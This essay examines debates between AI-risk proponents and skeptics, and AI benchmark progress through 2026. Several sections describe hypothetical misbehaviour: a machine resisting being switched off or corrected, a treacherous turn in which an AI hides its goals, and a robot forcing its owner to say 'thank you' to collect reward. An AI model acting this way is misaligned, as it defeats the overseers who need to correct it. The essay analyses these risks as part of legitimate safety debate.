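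The remedies in the paper also give Pinker some support. If people keep updating the objective to cover what they currently care about most, the robot can make things better at every step. In the town, somebody would notice the even split and stop the machine there. But this guarantee holds only if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react or interfere with their corrections. Pinker's gradual engineering would work well on such a robot, but Bostrom was worried about a machine that is too fast to correct and has reasons to resist.

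Designers could instead require the robot to leave everything outside its objective unchanged, but they would have to do this for many things they hadn't listed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also cites *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, among other works, on limiting how strongly a system optimizes. A weaker optimizer might have stopped at five units for the farms.

### Understanding people without sharing their goals

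Davis saw no technical difficulty in getting a machine that understood morality to follow it. Bensinger replied that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them.

He also found a timing problem in Davis's proposal that a machine should do nothing that certain admirable dead people would have disapproved of. If engineers choose Gandhi and write the rule before they have a capable AI, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves. If they wait and ask a capable AI to work out the definitions, they must already know that it will answer honestly. Language models have made the definitions less of an obstacle, because they learn such concepts from text, but engineers still need to be able to trust the answer.

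Davis had compared morality to vision, another problem researchers would have to solve on the way to general AI. Bensinger thought the comparison failed because people disagree about ethics, so it is much harder to tell whether a program is improving at ethics than at visual puzzles. He also argued that poor vision makes a machine less capable, while bad ethics doesn't necessarily do so.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, answered the charge that a paperclip machine would be too stupid to be dangerous. In a 2018 video on the orthogonality thesis, he argued that the means chosen to reach a goal can be stupid but a final goal can't, though it may look stupid to someone who doesn't share it. A machine that pursues such a goal effectively isn't making a mistake.

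Pinker himself came close to Russell's argument earlier in their conversation, when he discussed programs that choose job candidates and repeat past discrimination. He said the trouble with such a system was not a lack of intelligence but that "we've given it the wrong goal". He did not explain why a more capable machine with the wrong goal should count as unintelligent.

Bensinger's comparison with a stranger doesn't address the main claim of Melanie Mitchell's essay against Russell, that a machine could not come to understand people so well without also picking up decent values. Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI* mentions that Mitchell and Russell later debated each other on the Munk Debates podcast.

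Russell raised a related puzzle with Pinker. A purely rational agent should avoid acquiring new goals, because it can expect to fail at its present ones if it does. Yet people aren't born with the preferences they have as adults, and Russell said that AI researchers have to understand how people acquire them. This is compatible with Mitchell's idea that a machine's goals could develop with experience, but it gives no reason to think those goals would be good.

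### Switching the machine off

Pinker denied that an intelligent system must try to survive. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because it serves the colony rather than itself.

We can learn little about instrumental convergence from either example. An iPhone doesn't make plans, and the bee's death helps the colony. Bostrom claimed that a planning machine has a reason to survive when its survival would help it achieve its goal. Russell told Pinker that he knew of no serious thinker in the field who believed a will to dominate was the problem. He cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that a powerful optimizer with almost any goals would try to gain resources. Writing for Scientific American, Russell complained that people talk about switching machines off "as if superintelligent machines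 are too stupid to think of that possibility".

*Human Compatible* proposes a remedy as well as warning of the risk. Russell wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat instructions as evidence about it. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a man who asks such a machine for paperclips, sees it start turning his dog into them, and shouts and lunges for the off switch. A machine with the fixed goal of making paperclips would have a reason to stop him, but one that is trying to find out what he wants learns from the lunge that it is doing something wrong, so it has a reason to let him turn it off.

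A machine can learn people's preferences only if it considers the right possibilities. One of Russell's examples is a person who values a paperclip at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A machine will never learn this if it doesn't consider that the value might depend on the day, but if it considers every possible dependence, it will never learn anything general. Russell also told Pinker that people's preferences can change, so a machine might satisfy them by changing what people want. He did not know how to draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable influence.

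### Testing, and talking about failure

Both men wanted engineers to test AI systems before using them, but Russell doubted that testing would be enough. Intel tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault. A formal proof would have caught it, but such proofs usually cover only what happens inside a program. For a powerful machine, engineers need to know that the outcome will be good when the program acts in the world. Russell thought they would have to simulate the entire world and all the ways the machine might use it.

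Pinker answered that a world too complicated for testers to predict is also too complicated for the machine to predict. He argued that a machine can't foresee the chaotic reactions of billions of people and has to learn about nature through experiments that take time, so a system that nobody can fully test is also unlikely to outwit everyone flawlessly. Russell agreed that some of the imagined feats are impossible, such as predicting what a person will say at a given moment a hundred years from now.

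But a machine can do harm without foreseeing much. Russell gave the example of the algorithms that choose what billions of people see on social media. They are very simple and have no model of human beings, yet they learn to influence people's behavior. He also described an online argument with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who had said that someone would have to be extremely stupid to put the wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell brought up maximizing clicks, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing that years earlier and, when asked why, said that it "was the incorrect objective."

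The story counts against Pinker's view that only idiots would make this mistake, but it also shows a company noticing the mistake and correcting it, as Pinker expected engineers to do. Russell's argument is stronger where a mistake would be hard to notice or impossible to reverse.

Pinker still thought that scenarios in which a machine gives everyone tumors in order to cure cancer were "exercises of human imagination", far from the failures that engineers normally plan for. Russell replied that safety work consists of describing possible failures, such as the molten sodium in a reactor touching the water in the turbines. He said the happiness and cancer stories similarly show how the simple objectives that people keep saying would make AI safe could go wrong. He invited Pinker to propose a better objective in his next paper.

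Pinker didn't offer an answer to Russell's challenge. He thought people should build tools for specific problems and refuse to give any general optimizer control over the world. This approach avoids the challenge only as long as companies build nothing more ambitious.

Russell and Pinker also drew different lessons from nuclear power. Russell said the industry lost its chance to provide cheap, clean electricity because it paid too little attention to the risks before Chernobyl. Pinker blamed exaggerated fear, since fossil fuels kill far more people than reactor accidents. He worried that talk of existential risk would hold back AI in the same way and use up people's limited "worry budget". The two lessons are compatible, because an industry can neglect a danger and the public can then overreact to the accident.

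### What the two men agreed on

Pinker said at the end that he mostly agreed with Russell about AI. Both thought that intelligence doesn't determine goals, that AI could bring enormous benefits and that deep learning would not produce general intelligence by itself. Russell did not expect superintelligence soon. Pinker conceded that he had perhaps "overestimated the common sense of the AI community".

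Russell did not think it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings. If researchers then couldn't find a way to prevent a catastrophe, he thought people would probably restrict further development or work out how to make AI provably safe. He compared himself and Pinker to two people who both expect sunny weather tomorrow but disagree about how to make sure of it. His forecast depended partly on people like him continuing to describe what could go wrong. He has since become more worried, saying in an interview reproduced in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) that the threat "feels quite a lot closer" than it had four years earlier.

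Aaronson, who had criticized Pinker's arguments in 2018, did not think AI was the most urgent problem either. He expected threats more ordinary than AI to arrive first, and made up a Yiddish-style proverb wishing people a future long enough for AI to become their biggest worry. But he noted that anyone who plans to stop bad AIs by building a good one nearly agrees with the people who worry about AI.

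### Goals that nobody wrote down

Russell's argument assumes that designers give a machine an objective and that the machine pursues it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares restated the danger for trained systems and were far more pessimistic than Russell. Nobody writes a goal into the billions of numbers that training adjusts or can reliably read one there afterward. Many aims could produce the same good behavior during training and lead to very different behavior later.

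Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped them do so by leading them to high-energy food. Their descendants now drink sodas sweetened with chemicals that contain almost no energy, because people came to want the sweetness rather than the result natural selection had favored.

If this is right, completing the list of human values would not be enough, because a machine trained on a perfect objective might still end up pursuing a different goal. The argument also weakens Pinker's complaint about foolish designers, since a machine could end up making paperclips without anyone asking for them. But engineers, unlike evolution, can test a model, find a fault and retrain it with a purpose in mind. The comparison shows that a selection process can produce unintended goals, but not how often careful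 training will do so.

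## Whether doubts about ability answer the argument about goals

The arguments of Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares were about what a very capable machine would aim at. Much of the skeptics' writing was about whether anyone could build such a machine soon. Someone could share the skeptics' doubts about that and still think Russell was right about goals.

### Three chances multiplied

A catastrophe of the kind Bostrom described needs three things to happen. Somebody builds very able systems, the systems have badly wrong goals, and nobody corrects this in time. The chance of all three is

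*P* = *A* × *G* × *U*

where *A* is the chance that very able systems arrive by some chosen date, *G* is the chance that their goals are badly wrong if they arrive, and *U* is the chance that people fail to correct wrong goals in time.

The percentages below are invented for illustration. Two readers doubt that very able machines will arrive soon, but only the second also thinks that such machines would probably have acceptable goals.

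| Reader | *A* | *G* | *U* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the timing only | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2% |
| The same reader after fast progress | 90% | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| Doubts the timing and the wrong goals | 10% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The same reader after fast progress | 90% | 5% | 40% | 1.8% |

Fast progress multiplies the danger by nine for both readers. The first reader's estimate rises to almost one in five, while the second's is still lower than the first's was at the start. "Not soon" lowers only *A*, so it is reassuring only while it remains true. Even without surprising progress, it becomes less reassuring as the chosen date moves further into the future.

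The other two factors, *G* and *U*, might rise along with *A*, because if very able systems arrived early, engineers would have had less time to learn how to give them good goals. Davis accepted something like this when he said that startling progress would make the safety problem harder.

Pinker would distrust the whole table. He wrote that when nobody can replay history and count the outcomes, a probability such as .01 or .001 is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". That is a good reason not to take anyone's total too seriously, but the table's structure doesn't depend on the numbers. A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor, so a skeptic who could show that *G* is tiny would not need to argue about dates.

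### From understanding to caring

Mitchell, Marcus and Davis, and Pinker all have an argument about *G*. They hold that general ability brings common sense, social judgment or a grasp of people's intentions with it. Their versions differ, but the shared argument is roughly this:

1. A machine able to overpower humanity would have to plan and act in the ordinary world, among people.
2. To do that, it would need common sense, including a good idea of what people want.
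3. A machine that understood what people want would not do things that nearly everyone would find appalling.
4. So a machine able to overpower humanity would not ruin the world for the sake of paperclips.

Risk proponents can accept the first two steps, since Bostrom's treacherous turn requires a machine that understands its makers. They dispute the third, because knowing what people want is different from being motivated to do it.

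The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell granted that the program might understand those problems. But if its designers had left them out of its goals, he wrote, "They are none of its concern." He compared the program to a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 when engineers make it a better driver.

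The car shows how engineers usually build such systems, with the skill separate from the destination. The example is less effective against Mitchell, who denied that a generally intelligent machine could have this structure. But she has to explain why such a machine's values would turn out well.

Mitchell's explanation is that the machine would absorb its values from human society, as children do. In a 2021 interview for Towards Data Science, Jeremie Harris asked her about sociopaths, who grow up among people and understand them. She answered that sociopaths still have emotions and a social life, and are not a great analogy for a machine. But she also said that they can be fairly intelligent, function very well in society and cause great damage. If a human upbringing sometimes fails to instill good values in someone with a human brain, it can at best make such values likely in a machine.

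Harris then asked whether a superintelligence that people had raised badly could be an existential risk. "It's possible," Mitchell said, but she saw it as a very distant risk. Here she moved from *G* back to *A*, because she relied on the date, which her account of upbringing was supposed to make less important.

Mitchell made another concession in the interview when Harris suggested that the real worry was a machine whose complicated solution had a harmful effect nobody expected, rather than one that decided to kill everyone to cut emissions. She called this a "good counter-argument" and added that the people who created Bitcoin were brilliant, but she wasn't sure they had foreseen the environmental damage from mining it. They presumably had common sense and ordinary human values too, so even a machine that cared about people might do serious harm by accident.

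Marcus and Davis rely on engineering for the third step. Once a machine has common sense, people can give it moral rules that it can apply. A critic had told Davis that philosophers had failed to solve ethics in two thousand years. Davis told AI Impacts that engineers don't need the ultimate solution, because they only have to stop machines from doing "spectacularly foolish and evil things". That is much easier than writing a complete list of human values. But on this account the machine behaves well because engineers succeed in making it follow the rules, so *G* depends on their skill.

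Pinker relies on his definition of intelligence. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Russell replied that Pinker was using "intelligent" to describe any machine that behaves as we would wish, and that engineers still have to find out how to build one. The definition therefore does not answer the argument about goals.

Lee did not address this step. He listed empathy and love among the things machines lacked, but he did not argue that a machine able enough to be dangerous would have them. His case for calm therefore depends almost entirely on *A*, and fast progress would weaken it more than Mitchell's or Pinker's.

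The argument from common sense was hard to test in 2019 because machines understood little. Researchers can now check whether systems that understand an instruction also follow it.

### When to start preparing

A danger can be distant enough that people don't need to prepare for it yet. Andrew Ng made this point with his comparison to overpopulation on Mars, which Shane repeated. Russell replied that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to act. When to start depends on how long the preparation will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If preparation takes thirty years and the danger is fifty years away, people can wait for twenty. If they know neither number, they risk starting too late by waiting.

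Russell also thought Ng's Mars analogy was a poor one, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments were putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He preferred to compare AI research to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

Russell and the skeptics had similar expectations about when superintelligent AI would arrive, but they reached opposite conclusions about what to do. Russell told Pinker in 2020 that he was reasonably confident it would arrive by the end of the century. This was later than most experts expected, and he thought Bostrom's view was about the same. Mitchell's estimate of "many decades" is compatible with that.

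The asteroid comparison is misleading in one respect. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's size and path, so engineers would know what they had to deflect, but nobody in 2019 knew how a superintelligent machine would work. Pinker pointed out to Russell that even the best forecasters do no better than chance beyond about five years. He also recalled that people in the 1970s worried about running out of oil, but the problem turned out to be too much of it. Early work on AI safety might therefore prepare for the wrong kind of machine. But if forecasts are that unreliable, nobody can be sure there is plenty of time either.

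Russell's proposal for machines that are unsure what people want is a useful test of whether early work can help. Slate Star Codex explains how it could solve a problem with rewards. Suppose a robot is rewarded when its owner says "thank you". A weak robot has to take out the trash to hear it, but a strong one could hold her at gunpoint and make her say it a million times. A robot that treats thanks only as evidence that it did what she wanted would gain nothing by forcing her to say it. Researchers could work that out before anyone built a robot strong enough to threaten its owner. However, Russell acknowledged that there was "no working example" of a machine that could learn preferences of realistic complexity.

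Davis thought this line of research was "too clever by half" and would not address the real problems. He preferred to put the effort into law and regulation. MIRI had already argued against leaving the technical problem until later, because engineers might be able to build a self-improving machine without first learning how to make it safe. Ordinary progress in AI would therefore not necessarily produce the safety methods in time.

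Russell ends his chapter on the skeptics with a joke he quotes, in which skeptics and believers both want "a couple of bright people" to start preliminary work and don't want anyone to panic, and differ only in which they say first. The joke doesn't describe Davis very well because, according to Long, he doubted that the risks were substantial and tractable enough to merit dedicated work.

### Tiny probabilities and killer gerbils

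As part of his complaint about the "worry budget," Pinker objected to multiplying tiny probabilities of human extinction by huge numbers of future lives. If extinction would prevent ten thousand trillion future lives, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it counts for as much as ten thousand deaths. With a large enough number of future lives, this reasoning can justify any expense to prevent any danger that isn't logically impossible, including Pinker's example of toxic killer gerbils.

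He is right to distrust this reasoning, but the case for preparing doesn't depend on it. Harris suggested to Mitchell that a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse would presumably be worth acting on. With about eight billion people living, a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. The AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys typically gave chances of 5% or 10%, which are also far from infinitesimal.

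Pinker could answer that these figures also only express confidence. The two sides would then have to argue about *A*, *G* and *U*, and the gerbil example doesn't help with that. For the gerbils, *A* is practically zero because nobody is trying to breed them. Russell's reply that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into AI was a reason to think *A* is much larger for superintelligence.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

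Pinker also thought that exotic dangers "dilute the sense of urgency" about real ones, because people judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it. He feared that talk of doom makes people give up, and cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. This is weak evidence, since people who already felt that way may have been more likely to expect the worst.

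Lee wanted attention for jobs, and Mitchell wanted it for unreliable machines, bias and faked media. Others have since complained more directly that talk of extinction distracts from such harms. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses a *Nature* editorial that objected to talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks. If the complaint is right, the people who read about catastrophe should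 have rated present harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of present harms | Effect of catastrophe headlines, earlier experiment | Effect in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only one of the six effects points toward distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not appear again in the larger June experiment. The headlines made participants think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but they still considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

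In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The participants read a few headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. They could also give every risk a high rating, whereas a government has to divide a budget. The results are about harms from AI, while Pinker was mainly worried about climate change and nuclear war.

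Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has failed to mobilize the public in a lasting way, partly because people avoid thinking about death. After testing messages on 1,063 respondents, they recommended talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They work for organizations that want more public pressure on AI policy, so they had no obvious reason to play down a message that worked.

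Pinker was at least as concerned about researchers, and a survey of the public can't show whether clever people are wasting their careers. That depends partly on how much the distant and present problems have in common. Russell's book begins with social media and biased algorithms because he thinks they go wrong in the same way a superintelligence might, by doing what people told them to do instead of what people wanted. If he is right, research on one problem could help with the other. Such research would do less for the workers Lee worried about, because a machine that does exactly what its owner wants can still replace them.

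## Evidence on ability: what AI systems have done since 2019

The skeptics based their view that very able machines were far off on what machines could not do in 2019. Some had also written or recommended tests that they thought a machine would need common sense or real concepts to pass. Machines now do well on several of these tests, and the argument is now about what a high score means.

### The pronoun test

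Mitchell's puzzle about pouring water from a bottle into a cup is a Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. His 1972 thesis contained the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". They seem to rely on what they know about councils and protests.

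In 2010 Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, proposed such pairs as a test of machine understanding. Davis wrote most of the original collection, at about three an hour. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun, for example, will be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so programs that use tricks like this score 50% on average.

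*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a review that Marcus co-wrote, describes how programs improved at the challenge. At a contest in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another reached 90.1%. Mitchell's book, published that October, gave the best score as 61%.

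Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the machines had beaten the test without acquiring common sense. The test's designers had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, machines would have to as well. The winning programs had learned patterns from huge amounts of text, and their developers had usually trained them further on similar pronoun questions. When other researchers changed the training and scoring to remove unfair advantages, the programs did much worse. Hofstadter had predicted something like this in a 2011 email to Davis, warning that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding.

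This explains the 2019 results better than it explains later ones. As the review acknowledges, the follow-up experiments covered only programs trained specifically for the task, whereas newer models handle pronouns without such training. Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tests, such as reading a long document and answering free-form questions about it, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. People now use chatbots for both every day, although the answers are not always right.

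Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* treats the pronoun test as one example of a pattern in which people name a feat that would prove a machine intelligent, then change their minds once a machine does it. It offers three explanations. Intelligence may be easier to imitate than anyone expected, people may be too proud to credit machines with it, or it may always look like a collection of tricks to someone who can see how it works. Hofstadter doesn't fit the pattern, because he distrusted the test from the start. Davis and Marcus had expected more from it and called its defeat "sobering".

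### Solving puzzles for the right reason

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles resemble the Bongard problems in Mitchell's book.

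Mitchell suspected that a machine could solve one of these puzzles without having the concept behind it. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore wrote ten easy puzzles for each of sixteen concepts, such as "inside and outside". For the concept of sameness, one puzzle keeps only the objects with the same shape, and another keeps only the lines running in the same direction. Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480. With three guesses per grid, people scored 83% to 97%, depending on the concept. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 3% to 33%.

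Two years later the gap in scores had closed. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Mitchell's group, tested three newer models on the same 480 grids, this time with one guess. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right when it received the grids as rows of numbers. People, who saw pictures, got 73%.

The models also had to state the rule they had found, and the team judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designers intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each color, and removing the first two. This rule fit all the examples, but the numbers were arbitrary labels that a person looking at the picture would not have seen.

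About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7% for people. That supports Mitchell's view that machines still take shortcuts, though most of o3's correct answers did not depend on one. The human figure is uncertain because the team could not classify about 19% of people's rules. In the unlikely case that all of those were shortcuts, the human figure would be about 26%, so the true gap could be smaller than it looks.

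When the models had to work from pictures, their scores fell sharply. Even when it could write and run computer programs, o3 got only 29% right. But it stated the intended rule 40% of the time, so it often found the rule for a puzzle but failed to solve it. Counting only correct answers can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues built a program that generates new puzzles for the same sixteen concepts. They used it to make 1,600 puzzles that no model could have seen in training, each with ten test grids. The best model they tested got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A solver that knew each rule either perfectly or not at all would get about the same score on both measures. A solver with an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right would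 complete only about 1% of the puzzles. The best model's result lies between these two cases, which suggests that it often had a rule that was nearly right.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activity. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, produced similar patterns of activity even when the puzzles looked very different. This counts against the idea that networks learn only surface features, a complaint Mitchell made about the program that played Breakout. But the patterns did not match broader concepts, such as "inside and outside", nearly as well. The study covered only models that anyone can download, which in 2026 were weaker than the best commercial ones.

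### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has released two harder versions of his test. ARC-AGI-2 is another set of grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. Players are scored on how few actions they need compared with people who tried the same games.

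| Test | System | Date | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best contest entry | November 2025 | Low-cost contest | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | End of 2025 | Extended reasoning | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Maximum reasoning | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | High reasoning | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard harness, maximum reasoning | 62.7% |
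| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter, high reasoning | 99.9% |

The 2025 figures come from ARC Prize's account of that year's contest, and the Opus 5 figures come from its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The contest entries ran on a separate set of hidden puzzles, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of the commercial models.

The last two rows show the same model on the same games with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

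OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the test. Allowing those settings seems reasonable, since people who take the test also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But the difference in harness matters when comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, which had used the Standard harness.

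With either harness, this is a large change from the Breakout program in Mitchell's book. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. But ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while ordinary life is much more open-ended.

### Marcus's bets and Davis's tests

In 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 and listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do by then. Musk would have won if AI could do at least three, but he never took the bet. At the end of 2024 Marcus made a smaller bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. The bet covers ten tasks, four of them from the earlier list, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight by the end of 2027. Brundage gave Marcus odds of ten to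 one, and the loser's money goes to charity.

Some of the best evidence concerns mathematics. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 98% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level questions. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Pinker's 2019 statement that AI worked only on problems that didn't require abstract or stepwise reasoning is out of date.

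The marks in this table are provisional, since both deadlines are still ahead.

| Task | Bet | Late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Both | Disputed | Models can answer questions about video, but the bet allows no invented events |
| Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies | Both | Disputed | Models do this often, but "reliably" has no agreed threshold |
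| Turn any published proof into a form a computer can check | Both | Disputed | OpenAI's model did this for many of its own results, but not all |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Both | Disputed | Models write long programs, but few programs of that length are free of bugs |
| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | 2022 | Unmet | Robots still work best in controlled places |
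| Learn almost any new video game within hours | 2024 | Disputed | Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are simple and turn-based |
| Write short biographies without invented facts | 2024 | Disputed | Search helps, but errors remain possible |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | 2024 | Disputed | A program can look up each case, but someone has to judge the argument |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | 2024 | Unmet | No such book has appeared |
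| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | 2024 | Unmet | No such screenplay has appeared |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries | 2024 | Disputed | The mathematical results are substantial, but the bet asks for a change of paradigm |

Marcus is in a stronger position against Brundage than he would have been against Musk. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, and it may fail two on the prizewinning books and screenplays alone. He could lose even if AI did everything on the list that an ordinary competent person can do. The tasks on the 2022 list mostly require ordinary or professional competence, and Marcus would have lost that bet if judges accepted any three of the film, the novel, the code and the proofs.

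Davis supplied similar tests to AI Impacts in 2019, on stories, films and science questions. Language models now handle simple stories well enough that the reading program's mistakes about Almanzo and the wallet look dated. That story is no longer a fair test, because Marcus and Davis published the questions and answers, and a model may have been trained on them. Davis required a program to get every science question right, so a score of 95% would fail.

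AI systems have now mostly passed these tests, if the tests are interpreted loosely. In the same interview, Davis said he did not expect deep learning, the field's direction at the time, to solve common sense without a major turnaround. Much of the progress on these tests has come without the kind of turnaround he had in mind.

### Half the time is not good enough

Marcus and Davis had also complained about the gap between a system that usually works and one that people can rely on. The research group METR measures something close to this by giving AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and recording how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time.

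METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that.

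The horizon is much shorter if the model has to succeed more often. METR's original estimate for Opus 4.5, on an older set of tasks, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, roughly as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* says how steeply success falls. The two figures for Opus 4.5 give *b* ≈ 0.58.

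| Required success rate | Longest task for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |

The last two rows are rough because they extend the curve beyond METR's published estimates. They show why someone can be amazed by a model's best work and still be unwilling to let it manage a bank account unsupervised. However, the 80% horizon has been growing quickly too. The UK's AI Security Institute calculated in May 2026 that it was doubling about every four months. If that continues, reliability will follow raw ability after a short delay. Reliability matters less where a person or a program can easily check the result, as with a Lean proof.

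Progress on physical work has been slower. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. In a factory, engineers control the lighting and know every part in advance. Homes are less predictable because they have pets, children and drawers that stick. Marcus's imaginary robot that lifts an elderly man into bed would need to fail far less often than once in 25 attempts.

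Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, though only in areas it has prepared for. Pinker was therefore right that driving would be easier to automate than emptying a dishwasher, but his remark that self-driving cars were not ready for city streets is now out of date.

### Are today's systems hybrids?

Marcus and Davis predicted that AI would need a hybrid model, and many current systems do pair a neural network with symbolic tools. These systems write and run programs, search databases and check proofs in Lean. This supports some parts of Marcus and Davis's prediction more than others.

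ARC Prize found that Astra invented its own shorthand for its notes on ARC-AGI-3. The shorthand was a little like algebra, and Astra used it to record where objects were, how the controls worked and which moves it planned to make. In a separate experiment, where Astra could also write and run code, it wrote three programs for a maze game with guards: one to find a path, another to handle fighting and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened. This is very close to the cognitive model that Marcus and Davis described, which records who is where and has rules for what follows.

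But they had expected engineers to design these parts. Instead, a trained network wrote the rules itself, for games it had never seen. Richard Sutton's argument that general methods beat human knowledge fits this result better than theirs does. So Astra supports Marcus's claim that understanding needs such models, but weakens his claim that deep learning could not produce them.

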